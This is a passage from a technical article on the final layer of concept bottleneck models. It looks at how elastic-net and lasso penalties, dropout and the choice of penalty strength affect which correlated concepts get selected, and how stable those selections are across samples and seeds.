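Zou and Hastie use α for the ridge share, the reverse of the solver's convention. The bound also holds for a final layer trained with cross-entropy, because each class's residual is its label (0 or 1) minus a predicted probability and therefore lies between −1 and 1.

Zou and Hastie assumed that the two weights have the same sign. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, showed that the same bound holds when the signs differ, and tightened it for models that fit the data well. The subtraction makes both results plausible. If w_j is positive and w_k is negative, the L1 terms leave 2λ₁ on the left side, which further shrinks the difference between the weights. A model that fits well has small residuals, which can replace the 1 in the bound.

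For two concepts to have weights of opposite signs, √(2(1 − ρ)) must also exceed 2λ₁, where ρ is their correlation. At λ₁ = 0.1, if two concepts have a correlation above 0.98, one cannot count for a class while the other counts against it. The same is true of the lasso.

The bound guarantees similar weights when the correlation is very close to 1, but is of little use otherwise. For ρ = 0.95 and λ₂ = 0.1, it allows a difference of 3.2, although the weights in the running example add up to only about 0.4. For λ₂ = 0.001, it allows 316. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 at that λ₂, the correlation would have to be above 0.999999995. The theorem alone doesn't establish that the grouping effect is large enough to be useful, so a paper that cites the effect for its concepts needs to show this separately.

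### The two-concept example with a ridge term

In the example with ρ = 0.95, c₁ = 0.50, c₂ = 0.47 and λ₁ = 0.1, the lasso gave concept 1 a weight of 0.40 and dropped concept 2. The ridge term adds λ₂w₁ and λ₂w₂ to the two conditions. If both weights are positive, then

$$w_1-w_2=\frac{c_1-c_2}{1-\rho+\lambda_2},\qquad w_1+w_2=\frac{c_1+c_2-2\lambda_1}{1+\rho+\lambda_2}$$

The lasso divides the gap between c₁ and c₂ by 1 − ρ = 0.05. Adding λ₂ = 0.1 makes the divisor 0.15, three times as large, while the divisor for the sum only rises from 1.95 to 2.05. The ridge term therefore shrinks the difference between the weights far more than their total. Keeping λ₁ at 0.1 and changing α gives these weights:

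| α | λ₂ | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lasso) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.033 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

When α is above about 0.794, no value of λ gives both concepts a positive weight, so keeping both requires a smaller α.

Zou and Hastie prove that, apart from an overall rescaling of the weights, the elastic net is a lasso in which every correlation is divided by 1 + λ₂. They call this decorrelation, and it explains where the threshold comes from. In the example, concept 2 stays if the reduced correlation is below (0.47 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 0.925. The original correlation of 0.95 falls to 0.864 at α = 0.5, so concept 2 stays, but only to 0.949 at α = 0.99, so concept 2 is dropped.

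The same comparison applies when the training images change. By the earlier approximation for 100 images, the lasso keeps both concepts in 32% of samples and only the weaker one in 6%. The elastic net with α = 0.5 keeps both in about 77% of samples and only the weaker one in less than 1%. With α = 0.99, both percentages are within one percentage point of the lasso's.

The model at α = 0.5 explains 23% of the label's variance and the lasso explains 24%, so a builder who compares only their accuracy has little reason to notice any of this.

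### What α = 0.99 does and does not group

A ridge term evens out two weights when λ₂ is at least comparable to 1 − ρ. With λ₁ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, λ₂ is about 0.001, so the term matters for correlations of roughly 0.999 and above. The pair of near-synonyms from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.9999 and 10,000 images, is in this range. The lasso kept both in only 22% of samples, while the elastic net with α = 0.99 keeps both in more than 99%. The usual setting may therefore be enough for "a street" and "a road", but probably not for "grey wings" and "grey tail", which describe different things that tend to occur together.

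The sharing also depends on λ, because with α fixed, both parts of the penalty shrink as λ falls. In the running example with α = 0.5, concept 2 enters the model when λ₁ drops to 0.41 and leaves when it reaches 0.012. A builder who lowers λ to admit more concepts also weakens the term meant to make correlated concepts share weight.

A real concept model uses cross-entropy, whose curvature is that of squared error multiplied by the average of p(1 − p) over the images, where p is the predicted probability of the class. For the ridge term to have much effect, λ₂ must be comparable to that average times 1 − ρ. With 200 equally common bird species, p starts at 1/200 for every image, so the average is about 0.005. For two concepts with a correlation of 0.95, the product is about 0.00025. At α = 0.99, λ₂ reaches this value when λ is 0.025, so the ridge term can have some effect near the start of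 the path, where λ is largest.

Builders can end up choosing a much smaller λ. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) uses α = 0.99 and λ = 0.0008 for the 200 species of CUB, so λ₂ is 0.000008, about a thirtieth of the 0.00025 above. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the paper's scores have a different scale and the average of p(1 − p) falls as a model becomes more confident. But it doesn't suggest much grouping at a correlation of 0.95.

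Readers therefore cannot tell from the words "elastic net" in a method section whether correlated concepts enter together. They would also need α, λ, the scale of the scores and the correlations. A small ridge term can still be useful, because it makes the solution unique and can speed up fitting. Wong and colleagues attribute the speed of GLM-SAGA to its faster convergence on strongly convex problems, and the ridge term makes the problem strongly convex.

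### What the simulations found

Zou and Hastie's own evidence comes from much stronger ridge terms. In one illustration they generated 100 observations of six variables in two groups of three. Within each group the variables were noisy copies of one hidden factor, some with the sign reversed, and had correlations of almost 1 in size. The first factor had ten times the effect of the second. The lasso's path was unstable and did not reveal the groups, while the elastic net's was smooth and clearly separated the important group from the minor one. They used λ₂ = 0.5, about 500 times its value in the running example at α = 0.99. (Their λ₂ has the same scale as the one here.)

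They also compared prediction errors in four simulated settings, with 50 datasets each. The comparison includes two versions of the elastic net. The version that minimizes the penalized objective, which they call naïve, shrinks the weights twice, once through each part of the penalty. Their recommended version multiplies the result by 1 + λ₂ to undo the second shrinkage. The selected set is the same for both at given penalties. The table shows the median squared errors and the median number of nonzero weights:

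| Setting | Lasso | Naïve elastic net | Rescaled elastic net | Ridge | Nonzero weights, lasso / rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 variables, 3 relevant | 3.06 | 5.70 | 2.51 | 4.49 | 5 / 6 |
| 8 variables, all relevant | 3.87 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.84 | 6 / 7 |
| 40 variables, 20 relevant | 65.0 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 39.5 | 24 / 27 |
| 40 variables, 3 groups of 5 relevant | 46.6 | 45.9 | 34.5 | 64.5 | 11 / 16 |

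The last row most closely resembles a concept list with near-synonyms. The correlation within each group was 0.99, and the other 25 variables were noise. The rescaled elastic net kept a median of 16 variables where 15 were relevant, and its error was about a quarter lower than the lasso's. Zou and Hastie compare the elastic net to an oracle that knows the right variables, although a median count does not show which variables it kept.

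GLM-SAGA solves the naïve form. The naïve form's error was barely lower than the lasso's in that row and the highest of the four methods in the first row. Zou and Hastie say that this form performs poorly unless it is very close to either ridge regression or the lasso. Their results therefore do not show that adding a ridge term to a concept model's final layer would make the model more accurate. They also chose λ₂ separately for each problem, using validation data, while concept models usually reuse a fixed α.

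Real data give weaker support. On measurements from 97 prostate cancer patients, Zou and Hastie report a test error of 0.381 for the rescaled elastic net and 0.499 for the lasso. They selected a λ₂ of 1,000, which in effect makes the method assess each variable separately, ignoring the correlations. In *Exploiting Covariate Similarity in Sparse Regression via the Pairwise Elastic Net*, Lorbert, Eis and colleagues (2010) report 0.452 for both methods on the same data, also with 67 patients for training and 30 for testing. With so few patients, the elastic net's advantage in the first comparison could easily be due to chance.

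Breheny simulated 50 samples and 100 variables, five of them with equal nonzero weights, and set λ₁ = λ₂. When correlations were near zero, the lasso often estimated the weights more accurately. At high correlations the elastic net did better, and its advantage was much larger when the correlated variables were also the ones with equal weights, because grouping assumes that correlated variables have similar weights. Breheny advises against relying on any one value of α and suggests trying several with cross-validation. That is reasonable for prediction, but cross-validation will not reliably favour a setting that keeps correlated concepts together (see the 23% and 24% above).

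### What grouping costs

The elastic net keeps a concept partly because it is correlated with a useful one, whether or not it adds anything. In the running example, the weights without a penalty would be 0.55 for concept 1 and −0.05 for concept 2. At α = 0.5, concept 2 gets a weight of +0.09, which a reader would take as a second reason for the class.

The ridge term can also worsen the lasso's errors. In Zhao and Yu's example, the label depends on "a long bill" and "webbed feet" but not on their summary, "a water bird". At λ₁ = 0.1 and with unlimited data, the lasso gives the summary a weight of 0.3. Adding a ridge term with λ₂ = 0.1 raises the summary's weight to 1.1 and lowers "a long bill" from 1.7 to 1.1 and "webbed feet" from 2.7 to 2.0. Because the summary is correlated with both concepts that the label depends on, the ridge term shifts weight from them to the summary.

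Breheny gives an example from genetics in which grouping is clearly the wrong assumption. People often inherit two neighbouring variants together, although one is harmless and the other very damaging. He still considers splitting the weight between them a reasonable compromise, because the data can seldom show which variant is responsible. The compromise is harder to accept in a concept model if people read every nonzero weight as a reason for the prediction.

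A second drawback is that sharing makes each weight small. Suppose a list contains ten wordings of one concept, with identical scores and a correlation of 0.50 with the label. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, each wording gets a weight of 0.040, for a total of 0.40. An unrelated concept with a correlation of 0.15 gets 0.045, so ranking concepts by weight places it above all ten wordings. Deleting the smallest weights until a target number remain, as in VLG-CBM, could remove the whole group.

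When the number of concepts per class is fixed, near-duplicates can also displace other concepts. Suppose five wordings of the same property each have a correlation of 0.50 with the label, and an independent concept has a correlation of 0.40. With a ridge term, all five wordings enter together when λ₁ falls below 0.50, and the independent concept enters only below 0.40. A model limited to five concepts therefore includes all five wordings and omits the independent concept.

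*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives an example of such an explanation. Its model classifies an image through a tree of small decisions, each with its own concepts. For a photograph of a painted bunting, the concepts listed for the final step are "iridescent green wing coverts" and "iridescent golden-green wing coverts", both at 0.16. The classification is correct, but the two concepts give the reader nearly the same information. Wang and Paschke point out that the bird's most visible features, its blue head and red breast, are not among the selected concepts. This example does not test the elastic net, but an elastic net explanation limited to a fixed number of concepts could contain the same duplication.

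### Spreading weight by dropout

Schrodi and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their concepts are directions extracted from a trained network without a predefined list, and a gate removes concepts that seem absent from the image. They fitted the classifier with an elastic net, but found that sparsity still made it rely too much on a single concept, which fits the calculations for α = 0.99. They responded with concept dropout, which randomly sets each concept's score to zero during training; they used a probability of 0.2. A classifier that depends on one concept makes large errors whenever that concept is dropped, so training favours spreading weight over several concepts.

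For squared error, one can work out how strong this is. Let d be the dropout rate, and let the remaining scores be multiplied by 1/(1 − d) to keep their average unchanged. The random removal adds noise to the prediction, and its expected squared size is d/(1 − d) times the sum of w_j²z_j². For standardized scores, dropout therefore has the same effect on average as a ridge term with

$$\lambda_2=\frac{d}{1-d}$$

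A dropout rate of 0.2 gives λ₂ = 0.25. In the running example, the weights become 0.225 and 0.125, so both concepts stay. With cross-entropy, both the loss and the penalty added by dropout are approximately multiplied by the average of p(1 − p). Lowering λ weakens the elastic net's ridge term but not the dropout penalty. Schrodi and colleagues' model does not standardize the scores after the gate, so 0.25 is only an indication, but dropout probably spreads the weights there far more than the 1% ridge share does.

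The measured effect of dropout is less clear. When Schrodi and colleagues varied the dropout rate on ImageNet, accuracy was highest at an intermediate rate, and they say that dropout can improve performance. Their only tabulated comparison removes dropout and the gate together, which raises accuracy slightly, from 79.03% to 79.60% on ImageNet, from 74.58% to 74.64% on CUB, and from 50.86% to 51.90% on Places365. They attribute the difference to the greater sparsity of the full model. This comparison does not isolate dropout, and it does not measure how evenly the weights are spread or whether a second training run would select the same concepts.

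Two later papers use dropout for related purposes. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains several classifiers on the same concept detector, each with its own random mask, so that none can depend on a single shortcut concept. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) averages the text vectors of a class's concept phrases and randomly omits some during training to avoid depending on particular wordings. It uses all the phrases at test time.

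### A different trade-off for each pair

The elastic net applies the same mixture of L1 and ridge to every pair of concepts. Strong grouping for "a street" and "a road" therefore comes with the same ridge term for "a street" and "striped", where it has no purpose. Lorbert and colleagues designed the pairwise elastic net to avoid this. It takes a similarity R between 0 and 1 for each pair, such as the absolute correlation. If only two weights are nonzero, the penalty is proportional to

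$$R\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)+(1-R)\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)^2$$

For two identical concepts, R is 1 and only the ridge part remains. For two unrelated ones, R is 0 and only the squared L1 part remains, which is equivalent to the lasso at a suitable strength. With more than two concepts, the similarities must satisfy a condition that keeps the problem convex. If they do not, Lorbert and colleagues mix in extra ridge penalty until the condition holds.

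They prove a grouping bound for this method too. It is looser than the elastic net's, but they see the looseness as partly an advantage, because there is no reason to force similar weights on dissimilar variables.

The main test of the pairwise method was a simulation with 240 variables in two large clusters, 100 samples and six nonzero true weights of different sizes. The pairwise method kept 29 variables on average, the lasso 28 and the elastic net 38. The pairwise method's weights were closer to the true ones than the elastic net's in 84% of the trials, but the average distances were similar, at 8.10 and 8.44, compared with 10.97 for the lasso. However, the penalty in this test used the known clusters, which a builder would have to estimate. On the prostate data, where the penalty used ordinary correlations, the pairwise method's error was 0.464, no better than the 0.452 of the lasso and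 the elastic net.

The idea is attractive for concept models because the builder can calculate R from the concept scores instead of the phrases. However, the 4,505 concepts of the ImageNet model form about ten million pairs, and Lorbert and colleagues tested their solver only on small regression problems. They also leave open which similarity measure works best.

### How recent concept models choose

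In concept papers, α is chosen mostly for sparsity. Wang and Paschke leave the elastic net out of their main experiments and control the number of concepts directly, because tuning λ to reach a target number is laborious and has to be repeated for each dataset. In additional experiments with random concepts, they set α = 0.9 to emphasize sparsity. When comparing with Post-hoc CBM, an earlier model, they use its value of 0.99. Either value would leave only one concept in the two-concept example.

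They recommend the elastic net when one step of the tree has many concepts, such as the 100 per step in their bird model. The reason is again to limit the number of concepts in use. Their formula also divides λ by the number of concepts times the number of classes, so readers cannot compare their λ directly with values in other papers.

The stage at which a builder applies the penalty also matters. Wang and Paschke first choose the concepts for each step of the tree with a plain lasso, ranking them by the sum of their absolute weights over the classes. In their tests, this gave higher accuracy than four other selection methods, for example 92.26% on CIFAR-10 against 87.18% for the next best. But if the lasso drops a concept in favor of a near-equivalent, that concept may never reach the final classifier, and a ridge term or dropout applied there cannot restore it.

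## How the selected concepts change with the data sample, the random seed and the penalty strength

The examples so far had two or three concepts with known correlations. A builder who fits the final layer of a real concept model twice gets two lists of perhaps thirty concepts for each class. How well the lists agree depends on whether a swap between near-synonyms counts as a disagreement. It also depends on what changed between the two fits, because the sample of images, the random seed and the penalty strength each affect the selection differently.

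### Counting the overlap

Suppose a model has 200 concepts, two fits each select 30 of them for the same class, and 15 concepts are in both sets. The Jaccard index is the number of shared concepts divided by the number in at least one set, which here is 15/45 ≈ 0.33.

The Jaccard index is easy to understand, but the value expected by chance depends heavily on the size of the sets. Two random sets of 100 concepts out of 200 share about 50, which gives an index of about 0.33. Two random sets of 30 share only 4.5 on average, for an index of about 0.08. An index of 0.33 can therefore indicate real agreement between two sparse models, even though chance alone could produce it between two dense ones.

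Kuncheva's index corrects for this. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, count it and the Jaccard index among the most widely used measures. For two sets of size k that share o of T concepts, it is

$$\frac{o-k^2/T}{k-k^2/T}=\frac{oT-k^2}{k(T-k)}$$

The term k²/T is the overlap expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. In the example, it is (15 − 4.5)/(30 − 4.5) = 0.41. If the list had 4,505 concepts, like the ImageNet model's, the overlap expected by chance would be only 0.2 concepts, and the same overlap of 15 would give an index of 0.50.

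Kuncheva's formula requires sets of equal size, but a builder who tunes λ to a range such as 25 to 35 concepts per class will often get unequal ones. Sarah Nogueira's index, from her work on the stability of feature selection at the University of Manchester, allows for this. It also handles any number of fits at once, whereas the other indices have to be averaged over all pairs. With M fits, let f_j be the share of them that select concept j, and let k̄ be the average size of the selected set. The index is

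$$1-\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{M}{M-1}f_j(1-f_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{T}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{T}\right)}$$

The numerator measures how much the selection of a concept varies from fit to fit, averaged over all concepts. It is zero if every fit selects the same set. The denominator is the variation expected if each fit chose its concepts at random. For the two sets of 30, the index is again 0.41. It is also 0.41 for sets of 25 and 35 that share 15, because 30 concepts still appear in only one of the two.

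These indices ignore the weights, so they treat a concept as shared even if it counts for a class in one fit and against it in the other. They also ignore the order of the concepts, although an explanation usually names only the few with the largest contributions. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell propose a measure for ranked lists that suits this use better because it gives more importance to differences near the top.

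### When a swap counts as agreement

If one fit selects "a street" and the other "a road", all of these indices count two disagreements. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, argue that such a selection is stable because it always includes a feature with the same information. Their indices add the number of swaps between similar features to the overlap. Two features count as similar if the absolute correlation of their values is at or above a threshold, set at 0.9 in their tests on real data. In a concept model, this threshold applies to the correlation between concept scores, while the 0.9 in Label-Free CBM's filter applies to the phrases.

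Suppose the 200 concepts consist of 100 pairs of near-synonyms, with no strong correlations otherwise. The two sets of 30 share 15 concepts as before. Of the 15 concepts that appear only in the first set, 10 have their partner among those that appear only in the second, so the adjusted overlap is 15 + 10 = 25. Random sets would have an adjusted overlap of 7.8, so the index is (25 − 7.8)/(30 − 7.8) = 0.77, compared with 0.41 without the adjustment.

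The adjustment needs care when one set contains several versions of a concept and the other only one. Suppose an elastic net selects five wordings of a property and a lasso selects a sixth. An older index, which Bommert and Rahnenführer generalized from work on gene lists, gives this pair the maximum score of 1 because every concept has a similar one in the other set. Their own index counts only one swap and gives a score of about 0.45 if chance agreement is negligible. They tested four methods of counting swaps on every possible pair of sets from seven features and on sets selected from four real datasets. The four methods gave very similar results, so they recommend the fastest, SMA-Count.

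No index of this kind accounts for swaps between groups of concepts. In Zhao and Yu's example, "a water bird" has a correlation of only 0.67 with each of "a long bill" and "webbed feet". This is too low for such an index to count a fit that selects the summary as similar to one that selects the two features. Bommert and Rahnenführer acknowledge the general problem that existing measures rate a selection as unstable even when it alternates between sets that contain exactly the same information.

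For a concept model, it makes sense to report both an adjusted and an unadjusted index. The unadjusted index shows whether a reader would see the same reasons again, while the adjusted one shows whether the model would still rely on much the same information. A low unadjusted value with a high adjusted value suggests that proxies are replacing one another.

### A new sample of images

*Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (He and Yu, 2010), a review of methods for finding disease markers, attributes instability to small samples, several equally good sets of markers, and algorithms designed without regard to stability. Bommert and Rahnenführer give a similar list. Both lists concern instability when the data change.

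In the two-concept example, a new sample changes c₁ and c₂, the measured correlations of the concepts with the label. For ρ = 0.95 and λ₁ = 0.1, the probabilities calculated earlier imply that fits to two independent training sets of 100 images each select the same set of concepts 49% of the time, with an average Jaccard index of 0.71. With 1,000 images each, these figures rise to 73% and 0.87.

Selections agree less often when the concepts are near-synonyms, even with far more data. When two equally good concepts have a correlation of 0.9999 and each sample has 10,000 images, the lasso selects the same set only 35% of the time. The average Jaccard index is 0.52, or 0.83 if a swap between the two concepts counts as agreement.

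He and Yu cite a mathematical model of gene data in which stable selection needs at least thousands of samples, while typical studies have hundreds. Image datasets are often larger, but the near-synonym example shows that selection can still be unstable with thousands of images.

### A new seed for the solver

Rerunning the solver on the same scores with a different seed is a much weaker test. The final layer's objective is convex, so different runs cannot get stuck in separate local minima. GLM-SAGA processes the images in random order, but runs with different seeds can select different concepts only if there are several optimal solutions, which any ridge term rules out, or if the solver stops too early.

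Stopping the solver early can change which concepts are selected when they are correlated, because the objective is then nearly flat in some directions. In the running example (ρ = 0.95, c₁ = 0.50, c₂ = 0.47, λ₁ = 0.1), the lasso's optimal weights are 0.40 and 0, and the objective is 0.420. With weights of 0.20 and 0.20, it is 0.424. A solver that stops within 1% of the minimum could therefore return equal weights for both concepts.

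For the pair with a correlation of 0.9999, a typical chance gap between c₁ and c₂ is 0.00014. Choosing the wrong concept then raises the lasso's objective by only about one part in 7,500. If two solver seeds give different selected sets, it is sensible to tighten the stopping rule before drawing conclusions about the concepts. Perfect agreement across solver seeds does not show how the selection would change with new images.

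### A new seed for the concept layer

Retraining the part of the model that computes the concept scores changes the input to the final layer, so c₁, c₂ and ρ can all change even though the photographs and labels stay the same.

A small change in a concept's scores can change which concepts are selected. Suppose that, after retraining, the score of concept 1 has a correlation of 0.98 with its old version, and that the rest is noise unrelated to the label or to concept 2. Then c₁ falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and ρ from 0.95 to 0.93. At λ₁ = 0.1, the weight of concept 1 falls from 0.40 to 0.34 and the weight of concept 2 rises from 0 to 0.05, so concept 2 is now one of the reasons for the class. Collecting more images for the final layer would not remove this difference, because it comes from the scores.

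Some models learn their concepts instead of starting from a list, often with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A new seed can then change which concepts exist at all. The evidence on how much they change is mixed:

- *FaCT* (2025), which explains image classifiers through such features, compares autoencoders trained with different numbers of active features. Their stability scores are 0.76 for an earlier block of the network and 0.70 for a later one, where 1 is the maximum. It also cites a score of 0.5 from another paper for different seeds, on other models and data.
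- *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports much better agreement for the most strongly used concepts. Across five autoencoders with 4,096 concepts each, trained with different seeds on the same image and text vectors, these concepts were almost identical.
- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which studies language models, warns that features can have plausible explanations even if they do not recur with another seed.

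A learned concept with a convincing name may be missing from the next training run. The most strongly used concepts seem more likely to reappear, but a class that closely resembles others may depend on weaker ones. Comparing the selected sets across seeds requires first matching the learned concepts of one run to those of another, and matching errors will look like unstable selection.

### A new run of the language model

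When a language model writes the list of concepts, running it again changes the candidates. When Oikarinen and colleagues did this for ImageNet, the number of concepts left after filtering fell from 4,523 to 4,380, and accuracy went from 71.95% to 71.89%. They write that the concepts used and their weights "can be pretty different", although all are relevant. For one image, both models gave "wipes" and "toiletries" as important concepts, but with different contributions.

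This is direct evidence that the reasons can change while accuracy stays almost the same. But the comparison shows explanations for only two random images and gives no agreement index for the selected sets. It also changes several things at once, because the new list requires a new concept layer and a new final layer.

A new list can change the selection even among concepts that both lists contain. In the running example, concept 2 gets a weight of 0.37 at λ₁ = 0.1 if the list includes it but not concept 1. If the next run of the language model adds concept 1, the weight of concept 2 falls to zero, although its scores and its correlation with the label have not changed.

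### A different penalty strength

The selected set also changes along the regularization path, with no randomness involved. Keep ρ = 0.95 and c₁ = 0.50, but raise c₂ to 0.485. The gap is now 0.015, and by the earlier rule it must be below (1 − ρ)(c₁ − λ₁), so concept 2 enters once λ₁ falls below 0.2. With c₂ = 0.47, it entered only at about 0.003, with a negative weight. These are the weights along the two paths:

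| λ₁ | Concepts 1 and 2, if c₂ = 0.485 | Concepts 1 and 2, if c₂ = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 and 0 | 0.10 and 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 and 0 | 0.30 and 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 and 0.05 | 0.40 and 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.49 and 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.53 and −0.03 |

The two paths are identical down to λ₁ = 0.2. Below that value, a difference of 0.015 in one correlation determines whether concept 2 counts toward the class or stays out of the explanation until the very end of the path, where it counts against the class. With 1,000 images and σ² = 1, the gap between c₁ and c₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

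The model at λ₁ = 0.3 is not enough to tell which path it belongs to. The whole path is more informative because it shows whether a concept stays in the model over a wide range of λ or only appears near the chosen value. But the path still comes from one sample, and a concept can stay in the model for most of it simply because its correlation with the label was slightly higher in that sample than its proxy's.

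### How a target number hides the choice

Tuning λ to a target number of concepts per class can conceal a change in the selected set.

The third concept from the earlier example has a correlation of 0.15 with the label and none with the other two concepts, so it enters when λ₁ falls below 0.15. If the builder wants two concepts, the selected set is concepts 1 and 2 when c₂ = 0.485, but concepts 1 and 3 when c₂ = 0.47, because concept 3 then enters before concept 2. The two models fit about equally well. The first explains 22% of the label's variance at λ₁ = 0.16, and the second explains 23% at λ₁ = 0.14. A results table would show the same number of concepts and nearly the same performance for both, although the second reason for the class is a different property in each.

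Even on a single dataset, the method used to reach the target number of concepts can change which ones are selected. With c₂ = 0.485, the first two-concept model on the regularization path contains concepts 1 and 2. At λ₁ = 0.05, the model contains all three concepts, with weights of 0.38, 0.08 and 0.10. Deleting the smallest weight removes concept 2, leaving concepts 1 and 3. VLG-CBM needs less pruning than this, but its last step also compares weights that correlation may have shrunk.

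VLG-CBM sets a target for the average number of concepts per class and uses a single λ for all classes. New photographs of tigers can therefore change the λ that meets the target, which can change the number of concepts for "zebra". The explanation for a class then depends partly on how many concepts the other classes need.

Wang and Paschke set the number of concepts separately for each step of their decision tree, based on how many branches the step has and the average number of concepts allowed per step, with a minimum so that no step gets too few. This is a reasonable way to share out a limited number of concepts, but the resulting cut-off in their lasso ranking does not depend on how clearly the last concept kept differs from the first one dropped.

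The target number of concepts can have a large effect on accuracy. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) reports that a Label-Free CBM, using a CLIP model trained on 20 million image-text pairs, has an ImageNet accuracy of 7.7% with 5 concepts per class, 30.7% with 20 and 47.3% with 50. The statement that accuracy hardly changes therefore applies to exchanging one proxy for another, not to reducing the number of concepts. Tables of accuracy at fixed numbers of concepts are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how many different sets of concepts would have given the same accuracy.

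### Equally accurate models that rely on different concepts

A Rashomon set is a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for models in this set that differ from one another as much as possible. Such a group, called a Rashomon slice, shows how much the reasons for a prediction can vary among models that are about equally accurate on the same data.

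Ten concept bottleneck models were trained together. They share a frozen image network, but each has its own small trainable additions to that network, concept predictor and linear classifier. The training objective penalizes the largest classification error and the largest concept error among the ten, and rewards differences between their concept scores. For comparison, ten ordinary models were trained in full from different random seeds.

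Feng and colleagues counted a model as equally accurate if its combined validation error was within 0.03 of the best randomly initialized model's, which they describe as a tolerance of about 1.5 percentage points in both classification accuracy and concept accuracy. They report that the slice's classification accuracy matched or exceeded that of the alternatives on CIFAR-10 and on AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal classes with 85 attributes. Its concept accuracy was slightly lower on CIFAR-10.

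They tabulate exact accuracies only for pairs of classes that are easy to confuse. For indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, the models in the slice averaged 92.0% and 81.3%, against 88.7% and 72.7% for the randomly initialized models. For bobcats and leopards, the figures were 98.2% and 99.9%, against 94.2% and 99.6%. At least for these classes, the diversity did not lower accuracy.

To compare what the models rely on, Feng and colleagues ranked the concepts in each by SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. They took the ten most important concepts from each qualifying model and counted how many different ones there were in total. If ten models agreed completely, the total would be 10. The last row below gives the total to expect from ten random lists, calculated from the number of concepts in each dataset:

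| Models compared | AwA2 | CIFAR-10 | CUB | HAM10000 (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashomon slice | 59 | 61 | 63 | 57 |
| Different random seeds | 43 | 36 | 51 | 36 |
| Separate classifiers on shared concept scores | 33 | 19 | none qualified | none qualified |
| One model with random dropout | 19 | 14 | none qualified | none qualified |
| Random lists | 61 | – | 87 | 73 |

On AwA2, the top-ten lists of the models in the slice overlap hardly more than random lists would, although the models are almost equally accurate. Feng and colleagues trained these models to differ, so the result shows how different the models' reasons can be but doesn't establish how different they usually are.

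The row for different random seeds is more relevant to a builder who simply retrains a model. These lists overlap more than random ones but are far from identical. The totals include only models that met the accuracy criterion, so a method can have a lower total just because fewer of its models qualified.

Feng and colleagues say the randomly initialized models suffer from "conceptual collapse", meaning that they converge on the same concepts. For the two confusable pairs, the concept scores of different models had average cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.85, compared with 0.61 and 0.16 in the slice. This is consistent with the table, because models can produce similar concept scores and still give the concepts different importance in the classification.

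The models also differ on individual classes. Among the five strongest concepts for "beaver", one model in the slice relies mostly on the absence of traits such as stripes and the ability to fly. Another uses chewing teeth and small size. In a third, the absence of hands dominates, and "jungle" also appears, which Feng and colleagues consider spurious. All the concept predictions in these examples are correct, so prediction errors do not explain the differences.

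Feng and colleagues intervened on eight concepts for tigers, including "orange", "stripes", "big" and "claws", by reversing the predicted signs of five at a time. The same change had no effect on some models' accuracy on tigers but reduced that of others by up to 99.5%. This is stronger evidence that the models depend on different concepts, because it shows that the differences between their lists are not just an artefact of the SHAP ranking.

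The differences between the models do not seem to come from leakage, meaning extra information about the class in the concept scores. Feng and colleagues measured leakage in two ways on AwA2, and both measures were slightly lower for the slice than for similar models trained without the reward for diversity (0.157 against 0.184, and 0.038 against 0.044).

It is less clear how much of this applies to L1 selection, because the classifiers in the study are linear but not sparse. Feng and colleagues leave sparsity to future work. Most of the variation comes from the concept predictors, so it belongs with the effects of a new concept-layer seed. The lists differ much less in the row with separate classifiers on shared scores, which comes closest to isolating the final layer. But those classifiers were trained to make different predictions, and on two of the four datasets none was accurate enough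 to be included. The importance rankings also cover the whole dataset, whereas each set of selected concepts is for a single class.

Feng and colleagues see the variety as an opportunity, because a user who dislikes "jungle" as a reason for "deer" can pick another model of similar accuracy that gives it less weight. This is useful if the concept is a known shortcut, but it also lets the user's preferences shape the explanation. They acknowledge the danger of cherry-picking and suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting the whole slice. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also offers users several concept sets that explain the same data, using Bayesian sampling to find them.

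### When the image changes instead of the model

Several papers measure the stability of explanations under changes to the input. Their results are easy to mistake for evidence about the selected set.

Uyterlinde and colleagues compared the concepts active for a clean CIFAR-100 image with those active for a corrupted copy, using 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and weather effects. At the mildest level, the Jaccard index of a Label-Free CBM fell as low as 0.3 for noise, which means that two sets of equal size share a little under half of their concepts. Their own model places images and concepts in a curved space and treats a concept as active if the image lies inside the concept's cone. Its Jaccard index was about 0.3 higher on average and stayed above 0.7 even at the most severe level.

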